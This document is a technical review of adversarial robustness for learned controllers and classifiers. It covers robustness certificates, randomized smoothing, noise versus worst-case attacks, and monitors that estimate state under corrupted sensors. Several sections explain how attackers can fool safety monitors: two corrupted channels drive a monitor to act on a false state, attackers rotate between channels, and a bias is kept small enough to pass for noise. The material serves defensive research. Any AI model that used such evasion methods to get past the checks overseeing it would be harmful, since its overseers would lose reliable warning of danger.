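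In another test, a vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks, with errors of up to 0.05. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside a 10-metre square, while a standard filter that trusted the position estimate did not. GUARDIAN also became more cautious where the landmarks' layout made the position easier to falsify.

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of the safe set S. At ε = 0.1, one of the three let the machine leave S, and the other two kept it further from the edge than necessary. At ε = 0.2, one could no longer find a valid command, and the guarantees for the other two covered only an enlarged version of S. GUARDIAN kept the machine safe at both levels.

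The theorem depends on the designers supplying correct values for the network's maximum error and the attack's strength. The maximum error comes from calibration after training, so a change in the weather could invalidate it, much as it would a conformal bound. The designers must also know the attack's strength in advance. The method is hard to scale, because the work of solving the game grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

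### Is a certificate security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that people misread certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. They point out that a model that gives the same answer to every input would receive a certificate every time. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive one.

For example, suppose the correct readings are 1.0 m from the drone's altimeter and 0.2 m from its camera. The network's score is then −0.3, so the drone should not descend. An attacker raises the camera reading to 0.6 m. This gives the same input that was certified earlier for ε = 0.1, so the drone descends with a valid certificate.

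Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, assuming that the attacker changed the input by no more than ε. The original input then lies within ε of the altered one, and the certificate shows that both get the same answer. An attacker limited to 0.1 m could have produced the reading of 0.6 m only from a correct reading of at least 0.5 m, for which the drone would have descended anyway. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above are correct, but the operator has to know whether the attacker is limited to ε and can't learn this from the certificate.

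The changes a certificate covers also depend on the choice of norm. If all d numbers in an input can change at once, an L2 certificate of radius r covers changes of only up to r/√d to each. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 0.009 to every number, or roughly two brightness steps out of 255.

Cullen and colleagues warn that such misreadings could turn certificates into "security theater". They also note that an attacker can use certificates to rule out places to look for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

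Mangal and colleagues defend certificates by arguing that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. If a meaningless, invisible change alters a model's answer, the model must be relying on features that no person would use. They add that "means the same to a person" has no formal definition, whereas a distance can be part of a proof. Such a proof also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet. The share of test inputs that the model gets right and can certify is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within ε. This bound is subject to sampling error and requires inputs with different correct answers to be at least 2ε apart. A score against known attacks, like the one that fell when Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary, gives no such bound.

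The minimum-requirement argument is convincing for attackers who can edit the input directly, since anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is less convincing for attackers who use paint, because they can't control individual pixels. Passing a minimum requirement was never meant to make a system secure. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but they doubt that buyers will understand how limited the improvement is. A developer can reasonably use certificates to compare models, but an operator shouldn't treat one as evidence that nobody has tampered with an input.

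Rejecting every input without a certificate has a drawback too. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can make the system less useful by causing the certification check to fail. A drone that refuses to act on such inputs could hover until its battery runs out.

### Who picks ε?

Research on image classifiers sets ε largely by convention. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 for handwritten digits and 2/255 and 8/255 for small photographs, "to align with recent literature". Using shared values makes results comparable, but it isn't evidence about attackers. Human eyesight doesn't explain the values either, because the larger limit for digits is almost ten times the larger one for photographs. The limits for digits are presumably higher because digits are easier to protect. In the Zhang papers on agents, ε also follows convention, with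 the 2021 experiments setting it much as the 2020 ones did.

The choice of ε also depends on what researchers can prove. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a system that relies on randomized smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of an input) and classifies about 85% of unaltered small photographs correctly. The system's certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2. A larger ε covers larger errors but leaves most inputs without a certificate. The task itself also limits the radius that any technique can certify. If a drone must not descend at a reading of 0.30 m but should at 0.40 m, no network can be both correct and certified at both readings for errors above 0.05 m.

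For a deployed agent, the evidence for ε has to cover both the sensor's errors and what anyone with access to the sensor could do. A manufacturer's measurements can support a limit on ordinary errors but not on spoofing, where the attacker decides how large the error is. Limits were originally kept small because people would notice anything bigger. That reason doesn't apply when nobody is watching, as in a driverless taxi, where no passenger compares the camera's image with the street.

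### One per cent past the limit

A proof for errors up to ε gives no information about an error of 1.01 ε. Whether that error causes a failure depends on how much margin the design has left. If the drone holds its altimeter reading at 0.5 m, an error of 0.3 m, the largest the proof covers, leaves a clearance of 0.2 m. An error of 0.303 m leaves 0.197 m, so the drone still clears the roof. But an engineer who trusts the bound may decide to fly lower, since the proof holds for any reading above 0.3 m. At a reading of 0.301 m, an error of 0.303 m would make the drone hit the roof.

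Certificates can fail just as abruptly when a perturbation slightly exceeds ε. Suppose an exact verifier checks the two-neuron network for ε = 0.1 m. The altimeter correctly reads 1.0 m and the correct camera reading is 0.3495 m, which gives a score of −0.001, so the drone should stay where it is. An attacker adds 0.101 m, or 1.01ε, to the camera reading. The score rises to 0.201, and no further error of up to 0.1 m could make it negative, so the verifier certifies the altered input and the drone descends.

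With GUARDIAN, an attack of 1.01 ε can put the true state just outside the box, so that the filter tests its commands against a set of states that doesn't include the true one. This may do no harm if the machine is far from the edge of S, but near the edge the filter may approve a command that takes the machine out of S. GUARDIAN's runtime check won't reliably give a warning, because it tests whether the box is small enough, and the size of the box depends on the ε that the designers assumed.

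## Whether robustness to random noise and to worst-case perturbations imply each other

In general, testing an agent in random noise does not show whether it would withstand worst-case perturbations, and a certificate against worst-case perturbations does not guarantee robustness to random noise. A version of each inference is valid under stated conditions.

Whether robustness to random noise implies robustness to worst-case perturbations depends largely on the number of inputs. An error in a single altimeter can only raise or lower the reading, so an attacker has the same two directions available as random noise. In an image made up of thousands of numbers, the effects of random errors mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all push the system's output the same way.

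### Why random noise has to be larger

Suppose a drone averages the readings of 100 altimeters and comes to harm if the average is 0.5 m too high. An attacker who controls all 100 can add 0.5 m to each, which is an L2 distance of 0.5 × √100 = 5 m. If the errors are instead random and independent, with standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of only σ/10. Random errors will regularly shift the average by 0.5 m only if σ is about 5 m, and their typical L2 length is then 5 × √100 = 50 m. The noise therefore has to be ten times as large as the attack, a factor equal to the square root of the number of altimeters.

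Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of their d inputs with a threshold, are more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. In their example, a classifier must tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one. The vertical-line images also have a slightly brighter background, so a classifier that only adds up the brightness is always right. An attacker can make it mistake a vertical line for a horizontal one by slightly darkening every pixel, although a person can still see which way the line runs. Random noise brightens about as many pixels as it darkens, so the total hardly changes.

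A year later, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to neural networks. If the smallest change that alters a network's decision has length r, a change in a random direction typically needs a length of about √d × r to alter it, where d is the number of input values. The factor √d is about 55 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values and nearly 400 for one of 224 by 224 pixels.

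They also considered an attacker with partial control, who can choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace (any mixture of m random patterns). This attacker needs a perturbation of length about √(d/m) × r. If m is 1% of d, the factor √(d/m) is 10 for an image of any size, and a change ten times larger than an invisible one may still be invisible. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which corresponds to a factor of about 15. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

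For the averaged altimeters, the formula also holds if the attacker controls only m particular sensors. An attacker who controls 25 of the 100 has to add 2 metres to each reading, a perturbation of length 10 metres. This is √(100/25) = 2 times the length needed when the attacker controls all 100.

The result for neural networks requires the boundary between two answers to be nearly flat. The 2016 paper measures flatness by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times r at the boundary's most curved point. Without such a condition, the ratio between the random and worst-case distances could be almost anything. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r around the input, a random step of length r would reach it. If the errors filled one tiny pocket, random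 noise of any size might never land in it.

The researchers couldn't measure the curvature directly, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked flat except where three or more classes met. They also tested the formula on four networks, using subspaces with as little as 1% of the dimensions, and the average results were within about 10% of the prediction. For the VGG-19 network, the predicted factor was 10 and the measured factor was 10.4.

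### Turning an error rate into a distance

If the boundary is flat, an engineer can use the error rate in noise to calculate how far away the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, did this for image classifiers. Suppose the boundary is at distance D from an image, and every number in the image receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of how many dimensions there are, so

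error rate = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below z. Rearranging gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

The roof-crossing drone is the one-dimensional case. With σ = 0.1 m, an error rate of 3 in 10 million corresponds to a distance of 0.5 m.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original input. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of about 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small photograph, its typical length is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The classifier can therefore be right 99% of the time in noise about 24 times as long as the distance to its nearest error. To move that error out to 0.5, the developer would have to reduce the error rate from 1% to 3 in 10 million.

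To see whether real networks behaved like this, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified each test image 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The exception was a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the network and train it on the results. Its errors tended to be further away than predicted.

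The formula was less accurate for individual images. For one small photograph, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For a larger photograph of a panda, it predicted 0.246 and the search found 0.189. These searches looked for one particular wrong answer. When any wrong answer counted, the search found one for the panda at 0.024. The networks are from 2019 or earlier, so the close overall fit is evidence about that generation of image classifiers.

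A related theorem doesn't depend on the boundary's shape. It uses the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which concerns all sets of errors that Gaussian noise hits with the same probability. Among these sets, the one that lies furthest from the typical noisy input is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any classifier with an error rate below one half, it follows that

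median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

For any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. The theorem is about noisy images, so the clean image could be further from any error. But a deployed agent's readings always contain some noise, and an attacker who alters them starts from the noisy version.

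### What a certificate implies about noise

Suppose a classifier has a certificate for a small photograph with an L2 radius of 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, so practically every noisy copy lies far outside the certified ball. A classifier that was right everywhere inside the ball and wrong everywhere outside it would have a valid certificate but misclassify almost every noisy copy. Typical noise would fit inside the ball only if σ were below about 0.009.

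The mismatch is smaller with a single sensor, but it remains. The drone's worst-case guarantee covers altimeter errors of up to 0.3 m. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, about one reading in 740 is more than 0.3 m too high. An hour's flight therefore includes about 49 such readings, which the proof doesn't cover.

Certifying noisy copies of an image, instead of the clean image, gives a bound on the error rate under random noise through the isoperimetric inequality. If at least half of all noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, the error rate under that noise is at most 3 in 10 million. If ten random copies all pass, we can be 99.9% confident that at least half of all copies would pass, because otherwise the chance of ten passes would be less than 1 in 1,024. Confirming the same error rate by random testing alone would take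 over 20 million tests without a failure. However, such large certificates are hard to obtain for noisy images, and the result holds only for Gaussian noise with the assumed σ.

### Randomized smoothing

A defender can also add noise on purpose to obtain a worst-case certificate. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 length below

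r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result of this vote. Here p₁ is the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. If σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so r = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers. An attacker who shifts the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The defender knows only that the network gives the winning answer on 90% of the original cloud, and so has to consider every network that fits this description. The winning answer's share falls fastest when the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, the share reaches one half when the shift reaches σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.32. This is the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate where a network's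 errors are, with an error rate of 10%. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst possibility, so the guarantee holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone.

The added noise is far larger than the attack it protects against. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97, roughly 300 times the certified radius. Performance in random noise therefore does lead to a worst-case guarantee, but only for the vote. A much smaller change may still make the same network misclassify the image when it runs once without added noise, so the guarantee covers an agent only if it takes the vote before acting.

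Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, the vote was right for 67% of unaltered photographs, and both right and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, it was right for 44%, and both right and certified at a radius of 3 for 12%. A radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each.

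No one can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. Suppose the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer at σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but increases the radius only to about 0.95. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. At a 0.1% error rate, an agent that makes 36,000 decisions an hour could receive up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. A false certificate does no harm unless an attacker exploits it, but an attacker may be looking for such cases.

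In practice, the certified figures tend to be pessimistic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed system that detects attacks on computer networks, using only 200 copies for each certificate. Its measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. Part of this gap exists because the measured figure leaves out inputs that the system got wrong even without an attack. The researchers also prepared their attacks against a different model, and a stronger attack could close some of the gap.

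Smoothing with Gaussian noise is poorly suited to limits on each pixel. Changing every number in a large photograph by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the ImageNet results. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that for any noise distribution, not just Gaussian, the noise required for a fixed limit on each pixel grows with the number of pixels until it drowns out the image.

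*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an approximate calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast and raises certified accuracy. But smoothing is a technique for classification, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out. A controller that outputs a steering angle doesn't produce class votes to count, so it needs an extended version of the method.

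### One weakness or two?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy inputs and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Both come from the same set of inputs that the network gets wrong. A noise test measures how much of the space around an input this set fills, and an attack measures how close the set comes to that input. They also tested several published defences that had already failed against better attacks, and none of them improved performance in Gaussian noise. A noise test takes little compute and could have raised doubts about these defences much earlier.

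Passing a random-noise test is only weak evidence that a network can withstand worst-case perturbations. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For a typical pair, small attacks succeeded on about 90% of the test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. At least one caused an error on 0.17% of these images when the perturbations were up to twice the length of the successful attack, on 2.6% at up to five times the length, and on 41% at up to ten times. On ImageNet, random perturbations of up to ten times the length caused errors on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

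Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance of finding an error with random perturbations of a given size falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is compatible with the geometry Ford and colleagues describe. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until errors appeared and then worked out how close the nearest error must be, whereas Sutton and colleagues mostly used noise too weak to reveal any errors.

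The flat-boundary formula doesn't explain all of the results. For small photographs and perturbations of ten times the attack's length, it predicts that 2,000 attempts would expose about 0.003% of vulnerable images, but they exposed 41%. Perhaps the boundaries of these networks bend towards the image in some directions, or the attack missed closer errors. An engineer should check the formula on a new network before relying on it.

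The largest recent comparison treats the two properties separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, evaluated 229 models on seven sets of images. These are their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Right on unaltered images | Still right in weak noise | Still right in strong noise | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
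| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The weak noise changes each input value by up to about 0.03, or 8 brightness steps, and the strong noise by up to 0.12. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Training with random noise led to 99% success in weak noise but gave no protection against the attack. Adversarial training helped with both, and the researchers conclude that it generally also provides robustness to noise, but "not vice versa".

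"Free" overstates the result, because the noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. Out of all test images, the noise-trained network classified about 93% correctly in weak noise, and the adversarially trained network about 84%. In strong noise, the adversarially trained network did better, with about 80% correct compared with about 66% for the noise-trained one. An operator who expects only weak noise and no attackers would do better with the noise-trained network.

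The flat-boundary formula makes the 0% look less surprising. The weak noise has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so an error rate of just under 1% puts the nearest error only about 0.04 away. Changing every number by 8/255, the limit the researchers used in adversarial training, moves the input a distance of 1.74. Ford and colleagues trained with much stronger noise, up to σ = 0.4, and found that it improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

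Noise strength also matters for defences that add noise during use. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) studied networks that link images to text. Weak noise gave little protection against attacks, while stronger noise gave much more but gradually reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Under weak noise, the networks' internal responses to attacked images changed slightly less than their responses to unaltered ones, so a monitor that treated steady responses as a sign of safety would have rated the attacked images as safer.

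*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a standard between robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations. This standard, "probabilistic robustness", requires the answer to stay right for most perturbations within a limit but allows a small share of exceptions. Training for it avoids some of the accuracy loss that worst-case training causes. It is a sensible target for random faults, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can search for the exceptions.

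Training against worst-case perturbations can also make a network less accurate on images with random noise. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, which blacks out random pixels, the adversarially trained network was right 27.5% of the time and the ordinary one 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to turn each pixel fully black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

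Gaussian noise is also not a good substitute for other natural disturbances. The same researchers found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on small photographs from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog. Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy even more in both cases. A car that has to drive in fog therefore needs to be tested in fog, even if it has passed tests with random noise and with attacks.

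## When a monitor can tell a corrupted sensor from a noisy one

Guarantees against sparse corruption (errors of any size in a limited number of sensors) rely on a monitor, a program that compares the readings with one another and with a model of the machine. A monitor may only have to detect that something is wrong. It may also have to identify the corrupted sensors or recover the machine's true state. Recovery requires more good sensors than detection, so a product that "detects sensor attacks" may be unable to recover the true state during one.

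### Counting liars

Suppose several altimeters measure the same height without noise. If one reads 10 m and another 15 m, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third also reads 10 m, and no more than one of the three is corrupted, a majority vote correctly identifies the altimeter reading 15 m as the corrupted one.

| Altimeters | Corrupted altimeters a monitor can always notice | Corrupted altimeters it can always correct |
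|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A monitor can detect false readings if at least one altimeter is uncorrupted, because that altimeter's reading will differ from them, but it needs an uncorrupted majority to recover the true height. Without noise, recovering the height also lets the monitor identify the corrupted altimeters, because only their readings differ from it.

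### Why the theorem says 2q

The sensors on most machines measure different things, so a simple vote won't work. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi extend the vote to such machines. (The results on classifiers in the previous section are by a different Fawzi, Alhussein.) They assume a linear system without noise:

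x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how each sensor responds to the state. The error e can take any value on up to q sensors and is zero on the others. The monitor isn't told which sensors are corrupted, but the set stays the same throughout. A system is *observable* if correct readings over enough steps determine its state. The theorem is that a monitor can recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

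Suppose a monitor has to find the position and speed of a trolley that rolls along a straight track at constant speed. One position sensor is enough, since successive positions give the speed, but speed sensors alone can't give the position. If the trolley has three position sensors and two speed sensors, removing any two sensors still leaves a position sensor, so the monitor can correct one corrupted sensor. If the trolley still has five sensors but only two measure position, removing those two makes the position impossible to find, so the monitor can't correct even one corrupted sensor.

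The number is 2q because the attacker only has to fake half of the readings that distinguish two states. Suppose the true state and some false state would produce different readings on just 2q sensors. The attacker makes q of them report what they would in the false state, while the other q still report the truth. Either state then explains the readings with exactly q corrupted sensors, so the monitor cannot tell which is true. This happens with q = 1 when one position sensor reads 10 m and the only other one reads 15 m. If any two states differ on more than 2q sensors, a false state always requires more than q corrupted sensors to explain the readings, and the monitor can reject it.

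So q must be less than half the number of sensors. Hamza Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi also prove that almost every choice of A and C reaches this maximum, which for five sensors is two corrupted ones. The trolley falls short of it because its speed sensors don't respond to position. Real machines often have this kind of structure, so an engineer can't assume the maximum without checking.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, says that the state can be correctable even when more than half the sensors are corrupted. But the theorem behind this claim only puts the true state on a list of candidates, and Liu accepts that a monitor can't pick it out if it appears only once. Liu proposes arranging for the true state to appear several times and looking for repeated values, and argues that an attacker would find this very hard to prevent. With five altimeters, however,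 three corrupted ones that all report 15 m also produce a repeated value, and it appears more often than the true one.

Applying the theorem by checking every set of sensors may require up to 2ᵖ tests for p sensors, and Hamza Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi think a much faster general method is very unlikely to exist. Al-Eryani avoids most of this work for many networks by examining the natural patterns of motion described by A. This method took about three minutes to show that a simulated phone network with 503 measurement channels could tolerate 125 corrupted ones. Checking every set would have taken around 10¹⁴⁹ tests.

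Recovering the state from actual readings is also hard. The best method finds the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the readings, and no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. A faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies between actual and predicted readings, instead of the number of sensors that have them. For several altimeters measuring the same height at one moment, this gives the median reading. In general, the faster method corrects q corrupted sensors only if no q sensors ever respond to a change of state as strongly as all the others combined, so it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the theorem allows.

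### When honest sensors disagree too

If two altimeters each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the difference between their uncorrupted readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 m. To limit false alarms to one in 10,000 comparisons, a monitor must tolerate differences of up to 0.55 m. If corruption shifts one altimeter's readings by 0.3 m, the monitor detects it in only about 4% of comparisons. Averaging over 100 readings makes the same shift obvious, because the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.014 m.

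*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into a general method. With three sensors, one of which may be corrupted, the monitor runs a Kalman filter for each pair. Over a long series of readings, it checks whether each sensor's residuals are as small on average as noise alone would make them. It then uses the estimate from a pair that passes.

That pair may include the corrupted sensor, but it must also include an uncorrupted one, whose residuals would grow if the estimate were far from the true state. The monitor can therefore recover the state without identifying the corrupted sensor.

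With k of p sensors corrupted, the average squared error will almost certainly end up at most negligibly larger than that of a Kalman filter using the least informative set of p − k uncorrupted sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can always make its k sensors report zero, and they then carry no information even for a monitor that knows which ones they are.

Averaging is a problem for safety because a short, large error can cause a crash yet barely change a long average. Mishra and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't predict the noise in the uncorrupted sensors. The number of filters grows quickly with the number of corrupted sensors. A system with 20 sensors needs 190 filters if two are corrupted and 15,504 if five are.

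### A safety switch with corrupted inputs

Some systems use the state only to decide whether to intervene. In runtime assurance, a learned program controls the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller if the state gets too close to danger, so the learned program itself doesn't have to be verified. But the monitor relies on measurements to switch at the right time, and Al-Eryani asks how many corrupted measurement channels it can withstand in a mobile phone network.

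The monitor does not intervene in the learned program while the network's state is inside a *trigger set*, a region within the safe set. Without noise, it can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels exactly when the network meets the 2q condition. This result assumes that the attacker can also use the learned program to push the network in the direction that the sensors can't reveal. In some simulated networks with only one or two actuators, the attacker could not do this, so those networks were safe from this attack even without meeting the condition.

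The main simulation has six cells in a ring. Six channels carry reports from handsets, which an attacker may control, and two carry counters from inside the base stations. The network tolerates one corrupted channel, but Al-Eryani corrupted two. More than one state then fitted the readings, and the monitor acted on the one that suited the attacker, so its estimate of the load fell towards zero while the true load rose. The network left the safe set at step 16 and ended at almost 53 times the overload limit (the linear model has no ceiling), but the monitor never switched in the 30 steps.

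Risk rises gradually as random errors become more common, but here one additional corrupted channel removes the whole guarantee. The safe and unsafe explanations then predict identical readings, so the monitor could not tell them apart even with more data, a faster computer or quieter sensors.

The monitor can still keep the network safe if it interrupts the learned program more often. It considers every state that fits the readings and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. Against the same attack, such a monitor switched at step 13, and the load never exceeded 58% of the limit. A more cautious monitor switched at step 5, as soon as the explanations of the readings conflicted. A crude monitor that fitted all the readings by least squares also switched in time, at step 14, because this attack only partly distorted its estimate.

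The attacker can force the fallback whenever it likes by driving the load up to the trigger, and no monitor that reads only these channels can prevent this. The network then loses availability, the time during which the learned program can do its job. This is much better than an undetected overload, provided that the fallback is good enough to run the network for as long as the attack lasts.

Noise makes the cautious monitor interrupt more often. Suppose the learned program should run freely whenever the load is below τ₀, and the monitor switches at a higher level τ. Al-Eryani proves that this works exactly when

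γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where v is the largest total noise in the stretch of readings the monitor uses. The margin γ measures how strongly the least visible change in the safety-relevant state shows up after the removal of the worst 2q channels. In the simulated network, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so v can be at most about 0.046. If the noise is larger, the network remains safe but the monitor will sometimes interrupt without need.

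Two changes to the set-up can increase the number of corrupted channels the network tolerates. The first is to have the monitor determine only whether the network is safe, rather than the load of every cell. If safety depends on a single important cell, the six-cell ring then tolerates two corrupted channels instead of one. If it depends on the total load, the ring tolerates three. In other networks, such as a chain in which load moves only one way, this change makes no difference.

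The other change is to add channels that the attacker can't alter. With three base-station counters instead of two, the ring tolerates two corrupted channels if any channel might be corrupted. But someone who controls handsets can't rewrite a counter inside a base station. If only the handset channels are at risk, the ring tolerates corruption of all six, because the three counters determine the state by themselves. With two counters, the ring tolerates one corrupted channel under either assumption.

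The counters' placement also matters. Two adjacent counters did better than two on opposite sides of the ring, contrary to what most people would guess. Al-Eryani warns that the opposite could be true in a different network, so operators should calculate the best positions for their own network rather than copy these.

The calculated tolerance for corrupted channels can also be too high. When Al-Eryani fitted a model of the ring to its own simulated data, an error of about 0.14% in the model raised the apparent tolerance from one corrupted channel to three. The error made hidden changes appear detectable, though their effects were far too small for any real monitor to pick up. Counting only changes above a minimum margin as detectable brought the tolerance back to one.

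All these results assume that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who rotates between channels can defeat networks that withstand attacks on a fixed set.

### Attacks hidden inside the noise

An attacker can try to avoid an alarm by keeping the errors it introduces small enough to pass for noise. Whether this works depends on the detector, so researchers ask what the best possible detector could detect.

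A detector receives a series of readings and decides between two hypotheses: there is no attack, or there is one. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. A detector that always raises the alarm never misses an attack, but it is useless. To be better than a guess, it has to sound the alarm more often during attacks than at other times. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's chance of catching it exceeds its chance of a false alarm by more than ε, however long the attack lasts. (This ε is a difference between probabilities and has nothing to do with the size limit in certificates.)

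The usual measure of how distinguishable two sets of readings are is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p(y) is the probability density of the readings y in normal operation and q(y) is their density under attack, it is

D = ∫ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) dy

where log is the natural logarithm. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for the whole series of readings,

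D ≤ log( 1 / (1 − ε²) )

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) proves the bound in two steps. First, the best detector's advantage over guessing equals the total variation distance between the distributions, which is half the area between their curves. Second, that distance is at most √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), and setting this expression equal to ε gives the bound. For ε = 0.1, D must be at most about 0.01. A detector with a false-alarm probability of 0.1% will then catch the attack at most 10.1% of the time.

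Suppose an attacker adds a constant bias to a sensor with Gaussian noise. By the formula in Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the divergence for one reading is

D = ½ (bias / σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A bias of 0.1σ gives D = 0.005, so one reading says almost nothing about whether there is an attack. For independent readings the divergences add up, and n readings give 0.005n. If a detector has to catch a fixed share of attacks, the lowest false-alarm probability it can achieve falls roughly as e⁻ᴰ when the series is long. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, it therefore needs about

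ln(10,000) / 0.005 ≈ 1,800 readings

which takes three minutes at ten readings a second. The best detector would then catch the bias about 70% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, it would need about 2,500 readings.

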